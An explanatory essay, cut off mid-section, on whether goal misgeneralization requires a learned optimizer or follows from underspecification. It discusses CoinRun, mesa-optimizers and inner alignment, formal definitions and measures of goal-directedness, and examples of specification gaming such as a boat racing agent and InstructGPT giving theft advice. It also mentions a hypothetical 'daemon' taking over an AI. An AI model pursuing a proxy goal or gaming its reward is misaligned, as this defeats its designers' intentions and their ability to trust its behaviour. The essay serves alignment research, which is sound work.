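# Does goal misgeneralization require a learned optimizer, or does it follow from underspecification?

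## Background: correct feedback, wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it to pursue, even though their feedback was correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching the coin on levels where it was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent mostly ran past it and continued quite skilfully to the end of the level.

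The feedback was correct, since the game rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. Researchers explain the other goal in two ways. One explanation is that a learned optimizer, a search process with its own objective, formed inside the network during training. The other is that the training levels fit more than one goal, and the biases of the training process determined which one the agent learned, regardless of how the network works internally.

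### How training shapes a policy

The CoinRun agent is a neural network, which is to say a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in the picture on the screen and returns a move. The rule that leads from what a system observes to what it does is its policy. (A language model has a policy too: it turns a text into an answer.)

A reward is a number that the designers' code returns after each move. Formally, it is a function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) of the situation before the move, the move itself and the situation that follows. In other branches of machine learning the score measures error, so lower is better, but it plays the same role. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe training as gradually tweaking the parameters to improve that score. In rough outline, a game-playing agent first plays a batch of levels with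 its current policy. For every parameter, the algorithm then works out whether a slight increase or decrease would make the higher-reward sequences of moves more likely. It shifts all the parameters a little in those directions and repeats the cycle. This is gradient descent, and in CoinRun it ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels.

The training procedure never writes a goal into the network. The reward function is in the training code and affects the network only through a long series of small numerical adjustments. These adjustments strengthened anything in the network that helped bring the character to the coin in the training levels, whether it responded to coins or to the right-hand side of the screen. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the purpose that training shaped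 a system to serve from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. They point out that after training, the parameters remain but the system's output no longer depends on the training objective.

The training distribution is the range of situations a system meets in training and how often it meets each. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and later ones, which are then called "out of distribution". The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied a good deal in layout, but the coin's position stayed the same, so moving the coin produced a shift.

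A policy can fail under a distribution shift in two ways, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is capability misgeneralization, in which the system no longer acts competently. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It still steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and was penalized repeatedly, ending with less reward than if it had stood still.

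### A wrong reward and a right one

From the outside, goal misgeneralization looks similar to specification gaming, an older and better-known problem. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies another's homework to get the marks. Rudner and Toner cite a boat in a racing game that earned the most points by circling in a harbour and repeatedly setting itself on fire, without ever finishing the race. The reward was wrong in that case because it was based on points, when the designers wanted the boat to race.

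Shah and colleagues separate the two problems using three objectives borrowed from Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is the reward function or other score they build into training. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Rudner and Toner illustrate these with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal objective is to move the mug within a reasonable time without breaking anything. The design objective might be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and misplacement, and the revealed objective is what actually happens to the mug.

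Specification gaming is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues give a practical way to tell them apart, which is to check how the system scores on the reward it was trained with. A system that games its specification behaves badly but scores well, like the boat, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly, like the CoinRun agent that leaves the coin behind.

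The test works only if someone can still check the reward function, and sometimes people disagree about what the feedback was. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. The tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Rudner and Toner count this as misspecification, which seems right, because the tool's behavior matched its training examples. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is harder to classify. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, but they suspect that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative regardless. However, the human raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred such answers, in which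 case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy.

The designers of CoinRun always left the coin in the same place. In a sense, this choice of levels was a mistake, though a deliberate one in this experiment. Every score on those levels was still right, which is all "correct feedback" means here. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue and what the feedback correctly rewarded on the levels it covered.

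### Learned optimizer, underspecification, inductive bias

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A chess program that goes through possible moves and rates the results is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, since it searches through parameter settings. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a network found by gradient descent that itself runs such a search. The objective of that inner search, the mesa-objective, is not written by a programmer but is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training. Whether a network is a learned optimizer depends on its internal workings, so it cannot be determined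 from behaviour alone. Behaviour shows only the network's behavioural objective, which is the goal that best describes what it does.

Underspecification is the condition in which several different policies or goals fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues describe it in terms of two parameter settings, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on later data. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fit the training levels. The right-hand end was a proxy goal, one that earns about the same score as the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. The training levels contained no distinguishing situation, in which the two goals require different behaviour, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

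If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on inductive bias and partly on chance. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process more likely to reach one solution that fits the data than another. It can come from the network's architecture or the learning algorithm, and the usual example is a bias towards simple rules. Chance matters because training starts from random parameter values.

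### Daemons, evolution and a change of name

The worry about learned optimizers is older than the experiments. The Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization* entry cites a similar idea in a mailing-list thread by Wei Dai from 31 December 2003. It dates Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, the article that used the idea's early name, to "probably" 2016. According to that article, enough optimization pressure can turn a system into an optimizer itself, a "daemon", whose goals may differ from those of the process that made it. In one dramatic hypothetical, a daemon erupts inside an advanced AI and takes it over.

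The article uses human evolution as its model. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on more copies of their genes. Most of the organisms it produced, such as plants, only carry out fixed heuristics, but humans have brains that plan. Those brains aimed at things like food, friendship and love rather than at copying genes. In the ancestral environment, these goals went along with reproductive success, but circumstances have changed. An appetite for calorie-rich food now often leads to obesity, and some people who can plan decades ahead decide not to have children.

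This analogy is a weaker argument than its fame suggests, as the people who use it acknowledge. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny", and offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. Koch and colleagues note that evolution is very different from gradient descent. If we accept the existence proof, it shows that an optimizing process *can* produce an optimizer with a different objective. It does not show that a wrong goal has to arise that way, because the human case contains both of the suspected causes. Brains plan, and in the ancestral environment the pursuit of food or affection seldom conflicted with reproduction. Someone who thinks the inner search matters can point to the decision to remain childless, while someone who thinks ambiguity is enough can point to the sweet tooth, which misfires without any planning. Koch and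 colleagues use the analogy mainly in the second way, as a case of a difficult objective surrounded by proxies that are easier to predict and more often rewarded.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the talk of "daemons", which they found misleading and too anthropomorphic. In their account, a mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside it. They also introduced two terms that are still in use. Outer alignment is agreement between the programmers' intentions and the training objective, and inner alignment is agreement between the training objective and the mesa-objective. The second term has since widened. Shah and colleagues apply "inner misalignment" to any gap between the design objective and the revealed objective, whether or not the network contains an optimizer, so two writers who describe an inner alignment failure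 may be making different claims.

The CoinRun experiments followed in 2021. Koch and colleagues presented them as the first explicit demonstrations of the phenomenon in trained agents. They called it "objective robustness failure", after a term Hubinger had introduced the year before. The name "goal misgeneralization" came from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and Koch and colleagues adopted it in the 2022 version of their paper. They wanted to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards, and to tie the failure to generalization without depending on any notion of optimization. They conceded in a footnote that goal misgeneralization and misaligned mesa-optimization may be the same thing if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough.

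Current usage has followed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written largely for policymakers, lists two ways in which a model can become misaligned. In "goal misspecification" the goal that a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In "goal misgeneralisation" the model draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data", and the example is once again the agent that ignores the coin. The definition mentions no optimizer and no search. (Taken alone it is also rather loose, since a system that simply breaks down in a new setting may have drawn incorrect lessons too. Elsewhere the survey adds that the agents retain their capabilities.)

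Renaming the failure does not settle what causes it, and an example from the older literature could support either side. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a learned optimizer with the wrong objective by imagining an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent later enters a maze with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or fail altogether. Yet the problem arises entirely because "door" and "red thing" earned the same reward in training, and the result would be the same if the agent planned nothing and simply steered towards whatever was red.

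So the question has two parts. The first is whether goal misgeneralization requires a learned optimizer, or whether a network that runs no internal search over options can also pursue the wrong goal competently enough to count. The second is whether underspecification is enough for a system to learn the proxy goal, or whether some other condition must also hold. Even if a learned optimizer is not necessary, underspecification may not be enough, because a system trained on ambiguous data may still learn the intended goal.

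## What it takes to say that a trained system has a goal

Both parts of this question depend on what it means for a network to pursue a goal. The CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level, but that alone doesn't show that it has a goal, since a ball rolls to the bottom of a slope without having one. The two main definitions of goal misgeneralization, from the CoinRun researchers and from Shah and colleagues, are based only on behaviour.

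Both also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett held that any system that can be predicted well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives a more cautious reading, that the strategy's usefulness is good evidence of real agency. If Dennett is right, a good behavioural test settles whether a network has a goal, but on the cautious reading a network could pass without having one.

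### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the two stances into a calculation. It describes a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. Any system can be described either way, so the calculation compares how well each description explains the system's behaviour. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newtonian physics predicts its parabolic path directly, while a desire to reach the ground would leave the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is better described as an agent. It plays at a high level even without looking ahead through possible moves. A description of its mechanism is a long list of apparently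 arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

The published version of the CoinRun paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, builds its definition on this comparison. The calculation starts from a trajectory *τ*, the sequence of situations and moves that a policy produces, and works out its probability in two ways:

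*A*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) · *w*(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*

*D*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) · *v*(*d*), summed over devices *d*

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories *τ* there, the agent mixture *A*(*τ*) is greater than the device mixture *D*(*τ*). *A*(*τ*) is a weighted average, over candidate reward functions *R*, of the probability *p*(*τ* | *R*) that something pursuing *R* would produce *τ*. The weight *w*(*R*) is the one *R* had before the behaviour was observed. *D*(*τ*) is the corresponding average over fixed policies that pursue nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the behavioural objective as a probability distribution over reward functions, with *w*(*R* | *τ*) proportional to *p*(*τ* | *R*) · *w*(*R*).

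One finds *p*(*τ* | *d*) by running the device. Finding *p*(*τ* | *R*) is harder, because it depends on how competently we expect an agent to pursue *R*. A popular choice is to make the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(*R*(*τ*)). Another option is to train a real learning algorithm on *R* and see what it does, but Langosco and colleagues concede that this is intractable in practice.

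### The gridworld test

To check the definition, they applied it to a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They didn't train a network for this. Instead they generated trajectories that imitate four kinds of policy, all starting from random squares:

- The in-distribution policy takes the shortest path to a fixed goal square.
- The goal-misgeneralizing policy takes the shortest path to that same square, although the intended goal is now somewhere else.
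- The policy whose capabilities fail has memorized a single route. It moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross that route, which it then follows to the goal.
- The robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

Each candidate reward function gives 1 for a particular square and 0 for all others. One more candidate represents the intended goal, and all candidates have equal weight. Agents take a best move with probability 1 − *ε*, and the calculation averages over every *ε* from 0 to 1, so a system that often misses the best move can still count as an agent. Devices are much more limited. They detect only what kind of cell they are facing (empty, wall, start or goal) and look up their next move in a table.

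| Policy | −log *A*(*τ*) | −log *D*(*τ*) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing policy the gap is 15.9, so if these are natural logarithms, the agent mixture makes the behaviour about eight million times more probable than the device mixture does. For the broken policy, the device mixture is favoured by only about fourteen to one, and neither mixture explains the behaviour well. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for a system that moved at random for 100 steps, which had a probability of 0.08 of being an agent. A low probability of being an agent may therefore mean only that no goal on the list explains the behaviour,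 not that a simple reflex does.

This is fairly modest evidence for the definition. The researchers designed the misgeneralizing policy to go to a fixed square, and that square was on the list of possible goals. For CoinRun and their other trained agents, they proposed a plausible goal by hand. They also admit that a useful prior over objectives (the weights *w*) is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. The original test has the same limitation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small gridworlds.

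### Quick tuning and consistent behaviour

Shah and colleagues avoid the mixtures and define capabilities and goals separately. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if quick tuning would get it to perform the task well there, where "quick" means relative to learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already performs the corresponding task well, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three conditions hold in the new setting:

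1. The model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight using weights for cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. From two of her past choices the assistant learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, which fit those choices perfectly but favour expensive night flights. Here quick tuning can mean changing the three weights. The assistant is then capable of choosing the cheapest flight or the most expensive one, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that. Its bookings are also consistent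 with 0.999, −5 and 2, and with many other sets of weights. On this definition a system has no single revealed objective, even within one setting.

The two definitions disagree in several kinds of case. Suppose the coin in CoinRun is on a ledge that the agent can reach only with a jump it never learned, and the agent runs to the end of the level as usual. Its reward is low and its behaviour looks goal-directed, so Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, unless a little tuning could teach the agent the jump. Shah and colleagues' verdict seems better, since an agent that wanted the coin would have failed too. But it takes more work to reach, because strictly someone has to tune the agent to find out whether it could learn the jump that way.

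Simple reflexes can produce the opposite disagreement. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as querying the user at least once. But "ask a question first, then answer" is also a perfectly good device, perhaps a simpler one, and a comparison of mixtures might well favour it. (The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues covers only reinforcement learning, so it would first need extending to a prompted language model.)

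### The Cultural Transmission agent

The agent that visits coloured spheres is a harder test for both definitions, and a more natural one, because nobody designed the system to show the failure. Shah and colleagues call the example Cultural Transmission. In training, the agent could observe its past reward, and its partner disappeared at random times, so the agent had to watch the partner and remember the order of its visits. An extra training signal made the agent predict the partner's relative position, but nothing directly rewarded it for following. In the test, a partner was present throughout. When that partner was an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy.

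The agent follows its partner very well and clearly fails to visit the spheres in the right order, so the second and third conditions hold. The first is less certain. The agent can still get around obstacles and move from sphere to sphere, but to achieve the intended goal with an anti-expert beside it, it also has to work out the correct order by itself. Shah and colleagues point out that it could in principle detect from its rewards that something was wrong. Its skill at navigation doesn't show whether quick tuning would teach it to explore.

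Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, it doesn't matter whether this agent can achieve the intended goal, but the list of reward functions has to include "stay close to the partner". A device that always moves towards the partner would also explain some of the behaviour. But in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, its table would also need an entry for every view in which the direct route is blocked, so the agent mixture would probably explain the behaviour better. Langosco and colleagues warn that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into their framework, but that is less of a problem here because the partner follows a predetermined policy and can be treated as part of the environment.

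When its view is turned upside down, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map. It might even meet the first condition, since a little retraining could perhaps accustom it to the flipped view. This isn't goal misgeneralization because the agent's behaviour fits no other goal. But why not say that its goal is to stay near the top of the map, which it does perfectly?

### The objection that everything maximizes something

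Every policy maximizes some reward function, however foolish its behaviour. We can construct one by assigning 1 to whatever move the policy makes in each situation and 0 to any other move. If a failure counts as goal misgeneralization whenever some other goal fits the behaviour, then every failure counts, and the distinction from capability misgeneralization disappears.

Any policy can be described as pursuing a goal if the reward function may list the right move for every situation. A prior that gives longer reward functions less weight deals with this crudest case, because such a list is about as long as the policy itself and so has no advantage over a plain description of the policy. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior in which every additional bit of description halves the weight, but their experiments use a short list of goals instead. Shah and colleagues require a "non-trivial" task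 but don't define the term. None of these restrictions excludes the goal "stay near the top of the map", which has a short description and could easily be on a list.

That goal has to be compared with a non-agent explanation. In a gridworld with four coloured balloons as the possible goals, Orseau and colleagues scored several hand-made trajectories. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent (it scored 11.3 as an agent and 18.2 as a device, and lower is again better). So was one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. A system that ran in circles was classified as a device (18.0 as a device, 37.5 as an agent), as was one that followed the walls (20.1 and 45.6). If the upside-down agent just keeps pushing in one direction, it too is better explained as a device. However, the test only considers the goals on its list.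 Someone might have said that the wall-following system wanted to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals, so the test did not assess that explanation.

The result can also depend on the prior. One trajectory headed for a balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. With a prior that allows a change of goal, the agent explanation scored 30.3 and the device explanation 64.5, where lower is better. With a prior that doesn't allow one, the agent explanation scored 92.1, so the device explanation was better for the same behaviour.

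A similar difficulty arises in theory. If the devices include every possible program, one of them is an interpreter that takes any goal and computes the best moves. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount, however long we watch it. Penalizing devices for their computing time could avoid this, but it might make almost everything look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents a handicap to compensate. They accept that the final probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

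Testing whether a goal predicts new behaviour is more informative than checking whether it fits past behaviour. A reward function copied from past moves gives no prediction for a new situation, whereas a real candidate gives one that can turn out to be wrong. Langosco and colleagues used such a test in CoinRun to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin always was, or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, as "move right" predicts. One could test the upside-down agent by putting an obstacle between it and the top of the map and seeing whether it finds a way round. The Cultural Transmission agent has in effect already passed a similar test, because it kept following when the researchers replaced the expert with a partner it had never met.

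### Measures of goal-directedness

Several recent measures put prediction into numbers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimizes some utility function *U* than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the score is the largest value, over all levels of competence *β*, of

E[log *p*(move | situation) − log(1/*n*)]

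where *n* is the number of possible moves and *p* is proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of an imperfect cheese-seeker has an average log-probability of −0.50, and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect.

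The baseline here is randomness, not a device, so the triviality objection returns if *U* can reward the moves themselves, because any deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. More important for goal misgeneralization, a policy that does as badly as possible on *U* scores as highly as one that does as well as possible. An agent that follows an anti-expert through the worst possible order would therefore look strongly directed at the reward it is losing. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would correct this, but they omit it for simplicity.

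For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with poor measurements. This separates goals from capabilities, much as Shah and colleagues wanted to. But a low score shows only that the model is not fully pursuing the task the researcher chose, and leaves open what it is pursuing instead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why that is hard to infer. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can work out from its actions where it believes the food is. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs,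 and many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

There are also limits in principle. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on what we can infer from its past behaviour about its behaviour in new environments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the observations so far usually won't distinguish the two versions. According to the paper, measures that look inside the network have the same problem.

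This seems right about goals in general, but it is a weaker objection to the notion of goal misgeneralization. To show that the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal, we need evidence against "get the coin" and evidence that some other goal better predicts its behavior. We don't need to know whether that goal is "go right" or "go right until the level ends". That distinction matters when we want to predict what the agent will do in another new situation.

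### What a look inside would have to find

Neither definition mentions a search or an internal representation of the goal. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a system need not represent the goal or "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, therefore concludes that the known examples show only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization. Victoria Krakovna, who co-authored the paper by Shah and colleagues, agreed in an interview with Hadshar that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and that a system may just be following the wrong heuristic.

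A definition in terms of internal states would require more. Part of the network's internal activity would have to represent the goal, not only the objects around the agent. That representation would also have to influence the agent's choices, so that if researchers edited it from "right-hand end" to "coin", the agent would run just as skilfully to the coin. A stricter version, based on the view that only a system that searches has an objective, would also require a process that compares options against the represented goal.

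Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried part of this on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, which they told to walk to a goal square in a text-based grid. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified around 70% of the cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of these matches will be chance, since two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest path. Other probes could predict the model's next move 66% of the time after it had reasoned about the problem,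 but the exact sequence of its next five moves at most 7% of the time.

The evidence for influence is much weaker. When the researchers replaced internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, the model's choices changed only if they replaced it in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They leave the causal link as an open problem. The goal in this experiment also came from the prompt, whereas goal misgeneralization concerns a goal that comes from training. One of their behavioural results is closer to a goal from training. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. They suspect the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

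Behaviour and internal states can also point to different goals. The CoinRun network has two outputs, a choice of move and an estimate of future reward that guides its training. Langosco and colleagues found that this estimate was highest when the agent was next to the end wall, and that the coin made no discernible difference to it. Yet when the agent could pass through the wall, it ran past the position with the highest estimate. Anyone who defines goals by internal states would have to decide whether the agent's goal was the wall, moving right, or neither.

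Some current tests mix the two kinds of definition. Chiappetta and Mahari proposed the Functional Intentionality Test in 2026, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it. The test scores how stable a system's goal is when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. This measures behaviour, but the lowest level, "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive", is partly a claim about the system's internals. A system can meet one kind of definition without meeting the other, as AlphaGo's policy network does, since it is purely reactive but the intentional stance still suits it well.

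Hadshar also suggests that the distinction between behavioural and "actual" goal misgeneralization may be misplaced, because a capable system that behaves this way is functionally misaligned whatever its internal representations are. That is a strong reply if the aim is to predict harm. It also means that both standard definitions allow a network without any internal search to have a misgeneralized goal. Anyone who thinks a learned optimizer is necessary has to reject these definitions as too loose, or show that networks without search can't in practice behave competently enough to meet them.

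## Is it a failure of out-of-distribution generalization?

Both standard definitions of goal misgeneralization compare training, where the policy does well, with a later setting, where it does badly. That suggests classifying it as a failure to generalize outside the training distribution, a description that doesn't mention optimizers. Langosco and colleagues call it a type of out-of-distribution generalization failure. Shah and colleagues call it a strict subset of generalization failures, because it excludes every case in which the system simply breaks. This is still the usual view. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), for example, describes it as a well-researched out-of-distribution robustness failure.

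### The argument from a falling score

Write *J*(*π*, *P*) for the average reward that a policy *π* earns over situations drawn from a distribution *P*. The argument then has three premises:

1. *J*(*π*, *P*₁) is high, where *P*₁ is the training distribution, because training selected *π* for its reward.
2. *J*(*π*, *P*₂) is low, where *P*₂ is the later distribution and the reward function is the same.
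3. The policy *π* has not changed in between.

It follows that *P*₁ and *P*₂ differ, since one policy can't have two different averages over the same distribution. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak, because two distributions can differ in many ways. Every new CoinRun level has a layout the agent has never seen, yet the agent handles most of them, and only the change in the coin's position makes it fail.

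*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a more useful notion, the "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", in which a proportion *α* of the training levels and a larger proportion *β* of the later levels are distinguishing situations. The shift is dangerous when *α* is close to 0 and *β* is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, *α* was exactly 0.

Nobody has to alter the environment to produce such a shift. In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gets a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the next monster that runs into the agent, but is worth nothing in itself. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which there were nearly always monsters about and shields were worth having, and then let it run for 200 steps. By then it had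 often destroyed all the monsters, but it went on collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The rules were the same throughout. The agent had simply lived long enough to reach a situation that its training episodes were too short to contain. (An agent trained on 100-step episodes did reach it, and behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.)

### Capabilities and goals on separate axes

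Most out-of-distribution generalization failures are not goal misgeneralization. Mikulik (2019) gave an early account of the difference in *2-D Robustness*, based on ideas he had developed with Hubinger and two other colleagues. People usually measure robustness as a single number, the drop in performance on the training objective when a system leaves the training distribution. Mikulik proposed two axes instead, one for how well the system's capabilities carry over and one for how well its alignment does. This separates an agent that breaks down from one that competently does the wrong thing, which a single number can't do because both agents lose reward.

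More robustness is not always better, because if a system's goal won't carry over to a new situation, we may prefer that its skills don't either. The Cultural Transmission agent, for instance, would have lost less reward when following the anti-expert if its navigation had failed too.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, turn this into an argument about how systems improve. They consider a policy that plans with two learned models. A transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), predicts the reward in each state. An agent called PlaNet uses roughly this approach. At each step it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the best candidates.

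Suppose an agent of this kind had learned CoinRun, and its reward model gave high values to the right-hand end instead of the coin. With a poor transition model, it would misjudge jumps and often die on the way. Improving that model would make it reach the end without the coin more often, which would reduce capability misgeneralization but increase goal misgeneralization. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods which normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

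That thought experiment depends on improving one model while leaving the other alone. In a single network, a larger size or more data could change both. Shah and colleagues note that increased scale often helps with robustness in general, but they list its effect on goal misgeneralization among the things still to study. One reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested in the comments that scale might fix capability failures and make alignment failures worse. But CoinRun does show that one network's capabilities can generalize when its goal does not. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize sequences of moves, which fail as soon as anything changes. The varied layouts prevented that, and so in a sense made the agent skilful enough to misgeneralize, but they did not correct the goal.

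Mikulik admits that measurement is the weak point of the two-axis picture. A commenter, William_S, proposed inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on that reward. More steps would mean that the original system kept more capability. But inferring the goal from behaviour is already half the problem. Another commenter asked for an example of a capability failure that isn't also a failure of the objective. The best answer was a robot that plans by search and does badly in a new domain because its search can't find a good plan. Its programmers wrote the reward function by hand, so its goal is known. Even so, an observer who assumed that the robot planned perfectly would infer a different reward function from its clumsy behaviour, and would mistake the capability failure for a goal failure.

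Evidence such as the effect of quick tuning lets us use the split in practice, but the two axes still depend on our assumptions.

Mikulik wrote about mesa-optimizers throughout, and began by calling mesa-optimization "a kind of robustness problem". But he expects trouble off-distribution only because training selected the system for its performance in training, which is equally true of a network that does no search. Someone can therefore accept the whole classification whether or not they think goal misgeneralization requires a learned optimizer.

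### Tree Gridworld

The third premise of the argument requires a policy that stays the same, but some systems never stop learning. Shah and colleagues built Tree Gridworld to see what happens then. An agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with 10 trees, and earns a point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back, at a rate that depends on how many are left. When there are *n* trees and fewer than 10, the chance of a new one is

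max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11))

The chance of a new tree growing is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop sustainably, slowing down when trees become scarce. The environment never resets, and the agent learns continually from 256 copies running in parallel.

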